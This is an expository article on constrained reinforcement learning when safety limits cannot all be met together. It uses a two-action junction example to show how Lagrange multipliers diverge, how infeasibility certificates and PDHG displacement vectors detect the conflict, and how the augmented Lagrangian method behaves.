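# How constrained optimizers behave when safety constraints cannot all be satisfied

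## What it means for safety constraints to be jointly infeasible

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers train a system to do a task well while keeping certain kinds of harm or resource use below fixed limits. For example, a delivery robot should be quick, but it should rarely bump into people and should not drain its battery. Training produces a *policy*, which is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing an action in each state. The limits are *jointly infeasible* when no available policy satisfies all of them at once, even if each could be satisfied on its own. The problem as stated then has no solution. The usual training algorithms don't check for this, so they still return a policy, which necessarily breaks at least one limit.

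### Policies, costs and limits

The mathematical model behind this work is the Markov decision process. At each step the system occupies a state and takes an action. It then collects a numerical reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its worth is the expected sum of rewards

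$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less.

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds one or more *costs*. A cost is a quantity that a policy accumulates in the same way as reward but should keep low, such as collisions or energy. Each cost $c_i$ has an expected total $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ and a *limit* $d_i$, the largest expected total that the designer allows. The problem is

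$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

The *violation* of a constraint is the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the limit, and zero if it does not.

The policies that meet every limit form the *feasible set*, and the constraints are jointly infeasible when this set is empty. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the set and assumes that it is not empty. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) allows for an empty set and assigns the problem an optimal value of minus infinity in that case. It also notes that the unconstrained problem, by contrast, always has an optimal policy.

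The limits apply to expected totals, so a policy can respect a collision limit and still collide occasionally. Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter limits that must hold at every step, such as a maximum torque on a robot's joint, and limits on the probability of ever failing (these fit the CMDP form if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise). Constraints also make randomisation more important. Eitan Altman showed in 1999 that the best policy in a finite CMDP may have to choose some actions at random, because randomising can satisfy limits that every deterministic policy breaks.

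### The Lagrangian and its multipliers

For a small problem with known dynamics, a linear program finds the best policy. Its unknowns are the frequencies with which the policy visits each pair of state and action, and a solver can report outright that no solution exists. Large problems with unknown dynamics close off that route, and many practical algorithms use *Lagrange multipliers* instead. A multiplier $\lambda_i$ is a non-negative weight on constraint $i$, and it folds the constraint into the objective:

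$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\,\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big).$$

While the multipliers stay fixed, the limits contribute only a constant. Finding the best policy is then an ordinary unconstrained problem in which each action earns $r-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i$, its reward minus its costs at the going prices. Nobody knows the right prices in advance, so the algorithm adjusts them as it goes, with a small step size $\alpha$:

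$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\;\lambda_i+\alpha\,(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i)\}.$$

If the policy violates constraint $i$, the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint increases. If the policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, the multiplier decreases, but never below zero. This update is *dual ascent* (sometimes called dual descent, because the same step goes downhill on a related function). The procedure alternates between improving the policy under the current multipliers and adjusting the multipliers to the current policy. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) applies it to computer-controlled characters in video games and traces it to work by Uzawa and others in 1958.

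### The junction example

Suppose a vehicle crosses a junction either fast or slowly. There is one state and two actions, so a policy is the probability $x$ of crossing fast. Crossing fast earns a reward of 1 and crossing slowly earns 0, so the expected reward is $x$.

Crossing fast risks a collision. The collision cost is $x$, and constraint A caps it at 0.3. Crossing slowly blocks a lane that emergency vehicles need. The blocking cost is $1-x$, and constraint B caps it at 0.5, so B requires $x\ge 0.5$. A vehicle can satisfy A by always crossing slowly or B by always crossing fast, but it cannot satisfy both, because the minimum $x$ that B requires is 0.2 above the maximum that A allows.

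| Probability of crossing fast ($x$) | Reward | Violation of A | Violation of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Between 0.3 and 0.5, the two violations add up to 0.2, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. Outside that range, the total is larger.

When only constraint A applies, the multiplier works as intended. The Lagrangian is $x-\lambda_A(x-0.3)$, or $x(1-\lambda_A)+0.3\lambda_A$. If $\lambda_A$ is below 1, the best policy always crosses fast and exceeds the limit by 0.7, so the multiplier rises. If $\lambda_A$ is above 1, the best policy always crosses slowly and stays 0.3 below the limit, so the multiplier falls. At $\lambda_A=1$, the two actions are worth the same and $x=0.3$ solves the problem. This multiplier is the rate at which the achievable reward increases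 with the limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 would add 0.01 to the reward.

Put constraint B back and the Lagrangian becomes

$$L=x\,(1-\lambda_A+\lambda_B)+0.3\,\lambda_A-0.5\,\lambda_B.$$

When the constraints are jointly infeasible, every $x$ the policy could use violates at least one of them. The multiplier on that constraint is still rising, so the updates have no fixed point.

### Four situations that look alike

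When safety constraints are jointly infeasible, at least one stays violated however long training runs. Other problems produce much the same symptom. A table of common failures in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two causes of persistent violations, a penalty that is too weak and a multiplier that reacts too late, neither of which involves infeasibility.

In the genuinely infeasible case, such as the junction example, no policy of any kind meets all the limits. A bigger network, more data or a better learning rate won't help. Someone has to change the limits, the way the costs are measured, or the vehicle's available actions.

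A network may also be unable to represent any feasible policy, even though one exists. Suppose A's limit were 0.6. Every $x$ from 0.5 to 0.6 would then be feasible, but a network that always outputs one definite action can produce only $x=0$, which breaks B by 0.5, or $x=1$, which breaks A by 0.4. Networks that randomise can have a milder form of this defect, which *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) measures as the irreducible approximation error of a restricted class of policies. The paper's guarantee for log-linear policies, which score actions by a weighted sum of features, requires the approximation error to shrink with the fourth power of the target error, so halving the target error requires an approximation error sixteen times smaller.

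Or the network could represent a feasible policy, but training has not found it yet. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes infeasible states from infeasible policies, for constraints that must hold at every step. A state is infeasible if no policy can satisfy the constraints from there, while a policy is infeasible in a state if that policy fails to satisfy them from there. In the paper's emergency-braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps drove into states where it could no longer meet its constraint. After 10,000 steps, the problem had essentially gone. The paper traces infeasibility to two causes, imperfect policy solving and improper constraint design, and more training fixes only the first.

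Slow discovery is easy to mistake for infeasibility because it affects the multipliers in the same way. Roy and colleagues observe that when a required behaviour takes a long time to discover, its multiplier can grow very large, which causes very large policy updates and destabilises learning. Their experiments also show why a failed search is weak evidence of infeasibility. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried 343 combinations of fixed penalties, and none produced a policy that met all three requirements and also did the task well. But with only two of the requirements, just 2 of 49 combinations had succeeded, so good combinations were already rare before the third was added, and a coarse grid could easily miss them.

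Even steady oscillation between satisfying and violating the constraints is weak evidence that they are jointly infeasible. Lu and colleagues show a standard multiplier method oscillating on a feasible constrained problem with two actions, the same size as the junction problem. Their own method converges on it.

Finally, the constraints may be jointly feasible but so strict that a policy satisfying them all is nearly useless. If constraint B is dropped and A's limit is tightened to 0.05, for example, the best vehicle crosses fast only one time in twenty. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on training under very strict limits, describes the risk of collapsing into policies that are trivially safe but ineffective at the task. This case is easier to recognise than the others because there are no violations and only the reward is poor. However, the low reward may come from the training method rather than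 the limits, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* traces useless conservatism to a multiplier that is too large or to an overestimate of the risk.

A single feasible policy proves that a problem is feasible. Proving that a problem is infeasible requires an argument that covers every policy, because failed runs are not proof, however many there are. In the junction example, cost minus limit, summed over both constraints, is 0.2 for every $x$, so at least one constraint is always violated.

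### Where infeasible limits come from

Limits that only restrain a system seldom conflict, since a system that does nothing can usually satisfy them all. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) train controllers for a mobile-phone network in which every base station has an energy budget and every user has a budget of handovers (switches between stations). Although the budgets belong to different parties and the same decisions use up both, they cannot be jointly infeasible, because switching off every station uses no energy and causes no handovers. Adding a minimum level of service would remove that guarantee. The junction also has a minimum requirement, since constraint B demands speed, though it is written as a limit on slowness.

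Different people often set such limits separately. A road-safety office might choose the 0.3 and a fire brigade the 0.5, both for good reasons, after each checks that the vehicle can meet its own limit without considering the other's. Ding and colleagues describe a related difficulty in resource allocation, where many users share one total budget. Somebody must decide how much each user may consume without knowing the right shares beforehand, often while the budgets change. In another of their cases, the constraints are minimum scores on several human preferences, and the right minimum is unknown because people's preferences vary.

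Designers also fix limits before they know which costs are achievable. Roy and colleagues remark that intuition alone is a poor guide, and that one earlier group first trained a system without constraints to see what range its costs fell in. This helps in setting each limit separately, but not in telling whether the limits can be met together. At the junction, unconstrained training gives $x=1$, a collision cost of 1 and a blocking cost of 0, and one can't tell from these figures that limits of 0.3 and 0.5 are incompatible. Roy and colleagues prefer costs that count how often a behaviour occurs, so that every limit is a frequency between 0 and 1. This makes limits much easier to choose, but both of the junction's limits are already frequencies, and they still conflict. Ding and colleagues mention a further problem for robots, which is that the safety constraints in training differ from those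 on the real machine, and modelling the real machine takes a lot of resources.

Emergencies can also make safety constraints jointly infeasible. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) studies networks that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions, with added safety constraints. In its driving example, the car's total acceleration must stay under a maximum $a_{\max}$. When a pedestrian is visible, the car must also brake at a rate of at least $v^2/(2d)$, the deceleration that stops a car travelling at speed $v$ within the free distance $d$. Both constraints can be met in ordinary driving, but no action satisfies both once $v^2/(2d)$ exceeds $a_{\max}$. For example, a car moving at 15 metres per second with 15 metres of free road must brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, which a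 comfort limit of 5 rules out. The constraints conflict at only a few recorded moments, but if they must hold at every data point, one such moment leaves the feasible set empty. Deleting those recordings would restore feasibility. Andrews and colleagues reasonably advise against it because the recordings contain expert behaviour in critical situations that an autonomous car may also meet.

Some problems are infeasible only by mistake. MOSEK's *Debugging infeasibility*, a manual page for a commercial optimization solver, gives errors in the formulation as the most frequent cause. In reinforcement learning, such an error can come from mixing two conventions. Some papers cap a cost from above, as here, while others, including one by Lu and colleagues, require a "constraint reward" to stay above a threshold. Copying a limit from one convention into the other without changing the sign turns "at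 most" into "at least".

### Slater's condition and the convergence theorems

Theorists have proved that many multiplier methods converge to a good policy. The proofs usually rest on *Slater's condition*, which requires a strictly feasible policy: one that meets every limit with room to spare. In symbols, there must be a policy $\bar\pi$ and a margin $\delta>0$ with

$$J_{c_i}(\bar\pi)\le d_i-\delta\quad\text{for every } i.$$

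Jeong and colleagues use this form of the condition and call it standard. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) imposes it for systems that must explore an unknown environment. Lu and colleagues assume it in all their main theorems. One of those theorems bounds how much computation a multiplier method needs before its final policy, the one an engineer would deploy, is nearly optimal and nearly within the limits.

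The condition does real work in these proofs, because it keeps the multipliers bounded. Write $J^*$ for the best achievable reward and $\lambda^*$ for the optimal multipliers. In a CMDP with a feasible solution, the largest value of the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ equals $J^*$ (theorists call this strong duality). The policy $\bar\pi$ is one candidate for that largest value, so

$$J^*\;\ge\; J(\bar\pi)+\sum_i\lambda_i^*\big(d_i-J_{c_i}(\bar\pi)\big)\;\ge\; J(\bar\pi)+\delta\sum_i\lambda_i^*,$$

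and rearranging gives

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^*\;\le\;\frac{J^*-J(\bar\pi)}{\delta}.$$

The junction with constraint A alone provides a quick check. The policy that always crosses slowly has a margin of 0.3 and a reward of 0, and the best reward is 0.3, so the multiplier can be at most (0.3 − 0)/0.3 = 1, which is exactly its balancing value.

Tran and colleagues use a bound of the same form, the number of steps in an episode divided by the margin. Lu and colleagues interpret the margin as the width of the feasible region and confine the multipliers to a box whose sides grow as the margin shrinks. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), strong duality holds without the condition, which is needed only to bound the multiplier for the learning algorithm. A lemma by Jeong and colleagues extends the idea from the optimum to the training run. Once the multipliers pass a threshold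 proportional to $1/\delta$, the policy the algorithm chooses must keep the weighted sum of the constraints below its limit, and the next update can increase the multipliers only slightly.

All this fails when the margin reaches zero, even if a feasible policy remains. If both of the junction's limits are 0.5, $x=0.5$ is the only feasible policy. Any pair of multipliers in which $\lambda_A$ is larger than $\lambda_B$ by 1 is then optimal, such as $\lambda_A=1$, $\lambda_B=0$ or $\lambda_A=101$, $\lambda_B=100$, so the optimal multipliers have no upper bound. *SB-TRPO* points to a common version of this case. If a cost is never negative and its limit is zero, no policy can stay strictly below the limit, so the multiplier can never decrease and the outcome depends heavily on its starting value.

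When the limits are jointly infeasible, there is no margin, so the premise of the theorems is false and they imply nothing about what the algorithm will do. The algorithm still runs, because it can evaluate the Lagrangian, improve the policy and update the multipliers whether or not a feasible policy exists. The multipliers diverge because some limit is always violated and the update keeps raising its weight. Training becomes unstable as the growing penalties outweigh the reward. When the engineer stops the run, the resulting policy may be $x=0.3$, $x=0.5$ or neither, and it makes a trade-off between collisions and blocked ambulances that nobody chose or was told about.

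## Why the multipliers grow without bound

If no policy meets all the limits, then there is a fixed set of weights under which every policy's weighted total cost is too high. Each update of dual ascent moves the multipliers further in the direction of those weights, so they grow without bound. The lack of a fixed point isn't enough to prove this, because the multipliers could also circle forever inside a bounded region, as they sometimes do on feasible problems.

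### Infeasibility certificates

Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected costs. At the junction, with the collision cost first and the blocking cost second, the attainable points form a straight segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The limits allow only points with a collision cost of at most 0.3 and a blocking cost of at most 0.5. No point on the segment meets both limits. The closest is (0.4, 0.6), which exceeds each limit by 0.1.

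In any finite CMDP, randomised policies make the attainable set convex, which means that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If the system tosses a biased coin before it starts and follows one policy on heads and another on tails, its expected costs are a weighted average of the two policies' costs, and changing the bias moves this average along the segment between them. (A policy that randomises at each step, with no memory of the coin, can produce the same expected costs.) The allowed region is also convex. When two closed convex sets don't meet and one of them is bounded, a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions) fits strictly between them.

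Let $w$ be a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, pointing towards the attainable set. None of its entries can be negative, because the allowed region extends indefinitely towards lower costs, and a negative entry would put part of that region on the wrong side. The allowed point closest to the hyperplane is then the corner where every cost equals its limit. So there is a number $\varepsilon>0$ with

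$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big)\;\ge\;\varepsilon\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

Weights that satisfy this inequality are an *infeasibility certificate*. They prove that no policy is feasible, since a feasible policy would make every bracket zero or negative, and the sum could not be positive. Every finite CMDP therefore has either a feasible policy or an infeasibility certificate, but never both. This result is a theorem of the alternative. The best-known example is Farkas' lemma, which covers systems of linear equations and inequalities.

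For the junction, the weights (1, 1) are a certificate, because $(x-0.3)+(0.5-x)=0.2$ for every $x$.

One can check a certificate without solving the constrained problem by finding the policy with the lowest weighted cost and comparing that cost with the weighted sum of the limits. Finding that policy is an ordinary unconstrained problem. At the junction, the weighted cost is $x+(1-x)=1$ for every policy, while the limits add up to 0.8.

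### Why the growth cannot stop

Write $\lambda_i^k$ for the multiplier on constraint $i$ after $k$ updates, and $\pi_k$ for the policy at that point. The update replaces any negative result with zero, which can only make a multiplier larger, so

$$\lambda_i^{k+1}\;\ge\;\lambda_i^k+\alpha\,\big(J_{c_i}(\pi_k)-d_i\big).$$

Multiplying each line by its certificate weight $w_i$ and adding them up gives

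$$\sum_i w_i\lambda_i^{k+1}\;\ge\;\sum_i w_i\lambda_i^k+\alpha\sum_i w_i\big(J_{c_i}(\pi_k)-d_i\big)\;\ge\;\sum_i w_i\lambda_i^k+\alpha\varepsilon.$$

The weighted total of the multipliers rises by at least $\alpha\varepsilon$ at every update, so after $k$ updates it is at least $\alpha\varepsilon k$. Since the weights are fixed, the largest multiplier must tend to infinity.

This argument holds however the algorithm chooses its policies, whether it uses the best response to the current multipliers, a half-trained network or a policy picked at random. It also covers the augmented Lagrangian method, which chooses the policy differently but raises the multipliers by the same rule. A smaller step size only slows the growth. Even if the step size shrinks like $1/k$, the steps still add up to infinity, so the multipliers grow like the logarithm of $k$. With a constant step size, the multipliers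 grow at most linearly, because the costs in a finite discounted CMDP are bounded.

### The junction with a step size of 0.1

Both multipliers start at zero, and the vehicle always uses the best policy for their current values. Crossing fast is worth $1-\lambda_A+\lambda_B$ more than crossing slowly, so the vehicle crosses fast when $\lambda_A-\lambda_B$ is below 1 and slowly when it is above 1.

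If the vehicle crosses fast, it exceeds A's limit by 0.7 and is 0.5 below B's, so $\lambda_A$ rises by 0.07 and $\lambda_B$ falls by 0.05. If it crosses slowly, $\lambda_A$ falls by 0.03 and $\lambda_B$ rises by 0.05. For the first 15 updates the vehicle always crosses fast, and $\lambda_B$ stays at zero because it can't go lower. Then $\lambda_A$ passes 1 and the policy begins to switch.

| Updates so far | $\lambda_A$ | $\lambda_B$ | $\lambda_A-\lambda_B$ | Next policy |
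|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 1.05 | slow |
| 16 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.97 | fast |
| 17 | 1.09 | 0.00 | 1.09 | slow |
| 18 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 1.01 | slow |
| 19 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.93 | fast |
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.05 | slow |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.85 | 1.05 | slow |
| 1,000 | 10.90 | 9.85 | 1.05 | slow |
| 10,000 | 100.90 | 99.85 | 1.05 | slow |

From update 15 onwards, the pattern of slow and fast crossings repeats every five updates. Each round contains two fast crossings and three slow ones, so the long-run share of fast crossings is 0.4. Both multipliers end each round 0.05 higher than they started, so each grows by 0.01 per update on average.

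A fast crossing raises the difference $\lambda_A-\lambda_B$ by 0.12, and a slow one lowers it by 0.08. The policy reverses whenever the difference crosses 1, so the difference stays near 1. The rises and falls must therefore cancel, which happens only if two crossings in five are fast. The sum $\lambda_A+\lambda_B$, however, rises by 0.02 at every update whatever the policy does, because each update adds the step size times the certificate's 0.2.

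Each policy in the run either always crosses fast or always crosses slowly, although the average rate of crossing fast is 0.4.

### Direction and speed in linear programs

For linear programs, researchers have worked out the direction and speed of the divergence as well. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming*, studied an algorithm known as PDHG, which handles very large problems because it needs little more than multiplying vectors by a matrix. Their results matter here because a finite CMDP is a linear program in its visit frequencies, and because PDHG updates its multipliers almost as dual ascent does. For the problem of minimising $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax=b$ and $x\ge 0$, one iteration is

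$$x^{k+1}=\max\{0,\;x^k-\eta\,(A^\top y^k+c)\},\qquad y^{k+1}=y^k+\tau\,\big(A(2x^{k+1}-x^k)-b\big).$$

Here $x$ holds the decision variables, $y$ the multipliers, and $\eta$ and $\tau$ are step sizes. Unlike plain dual ascent, PDHG moves the decision variables by a small step instead of all the way to the best response, and it updates the multipliers using $2x^{k+1}-x^k$, an extrapolated estimate of the decision variables' next value.

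In this notation, an infeasibility certificate is a vector $y$ with $A^\top y\ge 0$ and $b^\top y<0$. It proves that $Ax=b$ has no solution with $x\ge 0$, because any such solution would make $y^\top Ax$, which is at least zero, equal to $y^\top b$, which is negative.

Let $T$ be the map that takes one iterate $z=(x,y)$ to the next, so that each iteration moves $z$ by the displacement $T(z)-z$. A solution is a point that doesn't move. If there is no solution, every point moves, and the shortest possible displacement is the *infimal displacement vector* $v$ (with length measured in a norm suited to the algorithm). Wherever PDHG starts, its iterates approach a straight path along which each step equals $v$. Applegate and colleagues prove that the multiplier part of $v$ is nonzero exactly when the constraints are infeasible, and that it is then a certificate of infeasibility.

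They also describe what happens when the dual problem, which asks for the best multipliers, is itself infeasible. There are four cases, which Lu (2024), in *First-Order Methods for Linear Programming*, sets out in the same way:

| Original (primal) problem | Dual problem | Decision variables | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Feasible | converge | converge |
| Feasible | Infeasible | diverge | converge |
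| Infeasible | Feasible | converge | diverge |
| Infeasible | Infeasible | diverge | diverge |

Applegate and colleagues illustrate the cases with one small program. The first constraint is $x_0+2x_1\le 2$, the second is $3x_0+x_1\le 2$, and the third requires $x_0+x_1$ to be at least a constant $\beta$. The quantity to minimise is $x_0+x_1-\alpha x_2$, where $\alpha$ is another constant. Adding twice the first constraint to the second gives $5x_0+5x_1\le 6$, so $x_0+x_1$ can't exceed 1.2. The problem is therefore feasible with $\beta=1$ and infeasible with $\beta=2$, where the weights 2, 1 and 5 on the three constraints are a certificate of infeasibility. Because $x_2$ appears in no constraint, setting $\alpha=1$ lets the objective decrease without limit, which makes the dual infeasible, while $\alpha=0$ keeps the dual feasible. The four combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the four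 rows of the table.

A discounted CMDP with bounded rewards always has a feasible dual, because its total reward can't grow without limit. When its limits conflict, it therefore falls in the third row, where the decision variables converge and the multipliers diverge. At the junction, PDHG with $\tau=0.1$ converges to $x=0.4$ instead of jumping between 0 and 1, and each multiplier rises by 0.01 per iteration. The infimal displacement vector is zero for the policy and (0.01, 0.01) for the multipliers, which is the certificate (1, 1) multiplied by 0.01.

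Banjac (2021), in *On the Minimal Displacement Vector of the Douglas-Rachford Operator*, proves similar results for general convex problems and a related algorithm. The displacement vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one certifying that the primal problem is infeasible and the other that the dual is. The primal part is the shortest gap between two sets that must meet for a solution to exist. The junction also has such a gap, the vector (0.1, 0.1) from the allowed corner (0.3, 0.5) to the attainable point (0.4, 0.6). Multiplying this vector by the step size of 0.1 gives the amount the multipliers grow per update.

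Banjac's certificates require *strong infeasibility*, which means that the sets stay a positive distance apart. Some convex sets come arbitrarily close without meeting, like a curve and its asymptote. The displacement vector is then zero even though no solution exists. This can't happen in a finite CMDP, because its attainable set is closed and bounded.

### How solvers use the test

A solver doesn't know $v$ in advance but can estimate it from the iterates. Applegate and colleagues study three estimates:

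- the difference of iterates, $z^{k+1}-z^k$
- the normalised iterate, $z^k/k$
- the normalised average, $2/(k+1)$ times the mean of the first $k$ iterates.

All three converge to $v$ under PDHG. In general, the error of the differences shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the errors of the other two shrink like $1/k$. If the problem meets a further condition, PDHG eventually stops changing which variables are zero. From then on, the error of the differences shrinks geometrically, much faster than the other two errors.

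Plain dual ascent doesn't have all these guarantees. In the junction run, the difference of iterates keeps switching between (0.07, −0.05) and (−0.03, 0.05), but the normalised multipliers converge. They are (0.0109, 0.0099) after 1,000 updates and (0.0101, 0.0100) after 10,000.

Applegate and colleagues recommend checking the estimates periodically, which adds negligible computation, and stopping once one is an infeasibility certificate within a numerical tolerance. An alternative is to solve a second problem that penalises violations and is always feasible, but they estimate that this would roughly double the work.

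They tested the estimates on infeasible problems from Netlib, a public collection of linear programs. On four problems, the differences detected infeasibility fastest, after a slow initial phase whose length varied by orders of magnitude. On two others, the differences needed at least twice as many iterations as the normalised iterates to find a highly accurate certificate. Neither estimate is always better, so it makes sense to check both. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) reports that PDLP, a solver built on PDHG, checks both. It also describes a newer variant that repeatedly pulls the iterates back towards a starting point and then restarts from a better one. This variant reaches the fast geometric rate without the further condition.

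*Accelerating Linear Programming (LP) Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (Phillips, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple test for a solver that uses the differences. The weights on the inequalities must be non-negative, the variables must cancel when the solver adds up the weighted constraints, and the constants left over must contradict each other. At the junction, adding $-x\ge -0.3$ to $x\ge 0.5$ gives $0\ge 0.2$, which is impossible.

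Numerical certificates are never exact, so the variables cancel only approximately. Applegate and colleagues divide the largest remaining error by the size of the contradiction and accept the certificate if the ratio is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$. A feasible solution could still exist, but the absolute values of its entries would have to add up to at least $1/\epsilon$. With a tolerance of 0.0001, that total is 10,000. In a CMDP, the discounted visit frequencies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is only 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. The approximate certificate therefore proves that no feasible solution exists, as long as the test uses the original units, not rescaled ones.

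### Reading the conflict from the multipliers

The normalised multipliers also help to identify which constraints conflict. Each multiplier's share is its value divided by the sum of all the multipliers. At the junction, both shares approach one half. If a third constraint allowed fast crossings up to 90% of the time, its multiplier would stay near zero and its share would approach zero. The constraints whose shares stay positive are the ones in conflict. They cannot all be satisfied even if the other constraints are removed, because constraints with zero weight contribute nothing to the certificate's sum.

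A constraint can conflict with another even if its multiplier doesn't grow. Suppose a noise regulation, constraint C, requires $x\le 0.45$. The long-run share of fast crossings is still 0.4, which satisfies C on average, so C's multiplier stays near zero. An engineer might conclude that only A and B conflict, and drop A. Training would then diverge again, because B requires at least 0.5 and C allows at most 0.45.

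An *irreducible infeasible subset* is a group of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, but can be if any one is removed. The example with C has two such groups, A with B and C with B. Relaxing B is the only change to a single limit that resolves both conflicts. The constraints with positive shares form an infeasible group, but not always an irreducible one. If C required $x\le 0.35$, all three multipliers would grow, although B conflicts with A and C separately. A solver can find an irreducible subset by removing constraints one at a time and putting each one back only if the rest become feasible without it. With ten constraints this takes ten feasibility tests. Checking pairs is not enough, because three constraints can conflict even when any two are compatible. For example, a vehicle can spend at least 40% of its time in each of two lanes, but not in each of three.

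### Limits of the test

Large or growing multipliers are not by themselves evidence of infeasibility. Lu gives an example with the single constraint $x=3$, which is feasible. Simple gradient steps on the variable and its multiplier start close to the solution but spiral away from it. With Lu's step size of 0.2, each iteration increases the distance by about 2% until the bound $x\ge 0$ interferes. The multiplier swings between positive and negative values instead of growing steadily in one direction. PDHG converges on the same problem. An engineer should therefore test the normalised multipliers as a certificate and not just look at their size.

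In reinforcement learning, the costs are usually estimated from a limited number of trial runs. Suppose the measured sum of the junction's two costs has an independent random error with standard deviation 1 at each update. After $k$ updates, the conflict has added $0.2k$ to the sum of the violations, and the noise has typically added or subtracted about $\sqrt{k}$. The conflict's contribution is therefore twice the noise after 100 updates, but if the gap between the limits were only 0.02, this would take 10,000 updates. Noise can also make the multipliers grow on a feasible problem. If both limits are 0.5, the true sum of the violations is zero, but random errors accumulate while the floor at zero stops the multipliers from going negative. The multipliers then grow roughly like $\sqrt{k}$, and the normalised multipliers shrink towards zero only slowly.

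Averaging doesn't remove a consistent error. Suppose B's limit were 0.75, so that any $x$ from 0.25 to 0.3 is feasible. If the system overestimates the collision cost by 0.1, constraint A appears to require $x\le 0.2$, while B requires $x\ge 0.25$. The multipliers diverge, and the test falsely indicates a conflict.

The theory of the displacement vector also assumes fixed step sizes. Applegate and colleagues point out that if the step sizes vary, there is no single map $T$ and $v$ is not well defined. The multipliers still diverge if the limits conflict, since the argument for divergence requires only that the step sizes sum to infinity, but the theorems on direction and speed no longer apply.

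When a network can produce only some policies, multiplier growth doesn't reliably show whether the constraints can be satisfied. If A's limit is 0.6 and the network can only choose $x=0$ or $x=1$, every policy it produces breaks a limit, yet the multipliers stay bounded. No certificate exists in this case, because it would also have to hold for every mixture of the two choices, and some mixtures are feasible. If the network instead faces only constraint A, with its original limit of 0.3, and can't bring $x$ below 0.35, the multiplier rises by at least 0.005 per update forever, even though another network could output $x=0.3$. The certificate here holds only for the policies this network can produce.

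Constraints that are slow to satisfy are the hardest to distinguish from a real conflict, because their multipliers also keep growing until training finds a policy that meets them. An engineer can test for a conflict by using the normalised multipliers as weights and training a policy to minimise only the weighted sum of the costs, ignoring the reward. If the policy's weighted cost is at or below the weighted sum of the limits, these weights don't prove a conflict. If it is above, the test is inconclusive, because a better policy may exist. Proving a conflict requires a lower bound on the weighted cost of every policy that is above the weighted sum of the limits. A linear program can provide this bound when the dynamics are known, but ordinary training can't.

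## Which policy the optimizer settles on while the multipliers grow

The policy can converge even though the multipliers diverge. At the junction, only the difference between the multipliers affects the policy, and both can grow forever while the difference stays at 1. On convex problems, the augmented Lagrangian method converges in this way to the policy with the smallest sum of squared violations. At the junction, plain dual ascent reaches that policy only on average, and each policy it produces breaks one limit badly.

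### The augmented Lagrangian update

Magnus Hestenes and M. J. D. Powell independently proposed the method in 1969 for equality constraints, and R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and others soon extended it to inequalities. It adds a quadratic penalty on violation to the Lagrangian. With a penalty parameter $\rho>0$, one iteration is

$$\pi_{k+1}\in\arg\max_\pi\; J(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_i\Big(\max\{0,\;\lambda_i^k+\rho\,(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i)\}^2-(\lambda_i^k)^2\Big),$$

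$$\lambda_i^{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_i^k+\rho\,(J_{c_i}(\pi_{k+1})-d_i)\}.$$

When the second entry in the maximum is positive, constraint $i$ subtracts the ordinary Lagrangian term plus the quadratic penalty, $\lambda_i^k(J_{c_i}-d_i)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(J_{c_i}-d_i)^2$, from the reward. If the cost is far enough below its limit to make that entry negative, the term is constant, so lowering the cost further does not itself improve the objective. The second line is dual ascent with step size $\rho$.

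Plain dual ascent finds the best policy for the current multipliers and then updates them, so the policy may be a poor response to the new ones. In the augmented Lagrangian method, if the problem is convex, the policy that solves the subproblem is also a best response to the updated multipliers $\lambda^{k+1}$.

Rockafellar showed in 1973 that the method can be described entirely in terms of the multipliers. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. This is the dual function, which multiplier methods try to minimise. An augmented Lagrangian iteration computes

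$$\lambda^{k+1}=\arg\min_{\mu\ge 0}\Big\{g(\mu)+\frac{1}{2\rho}\,\|\mu-\lambda^k\|^2\Big\}.$$

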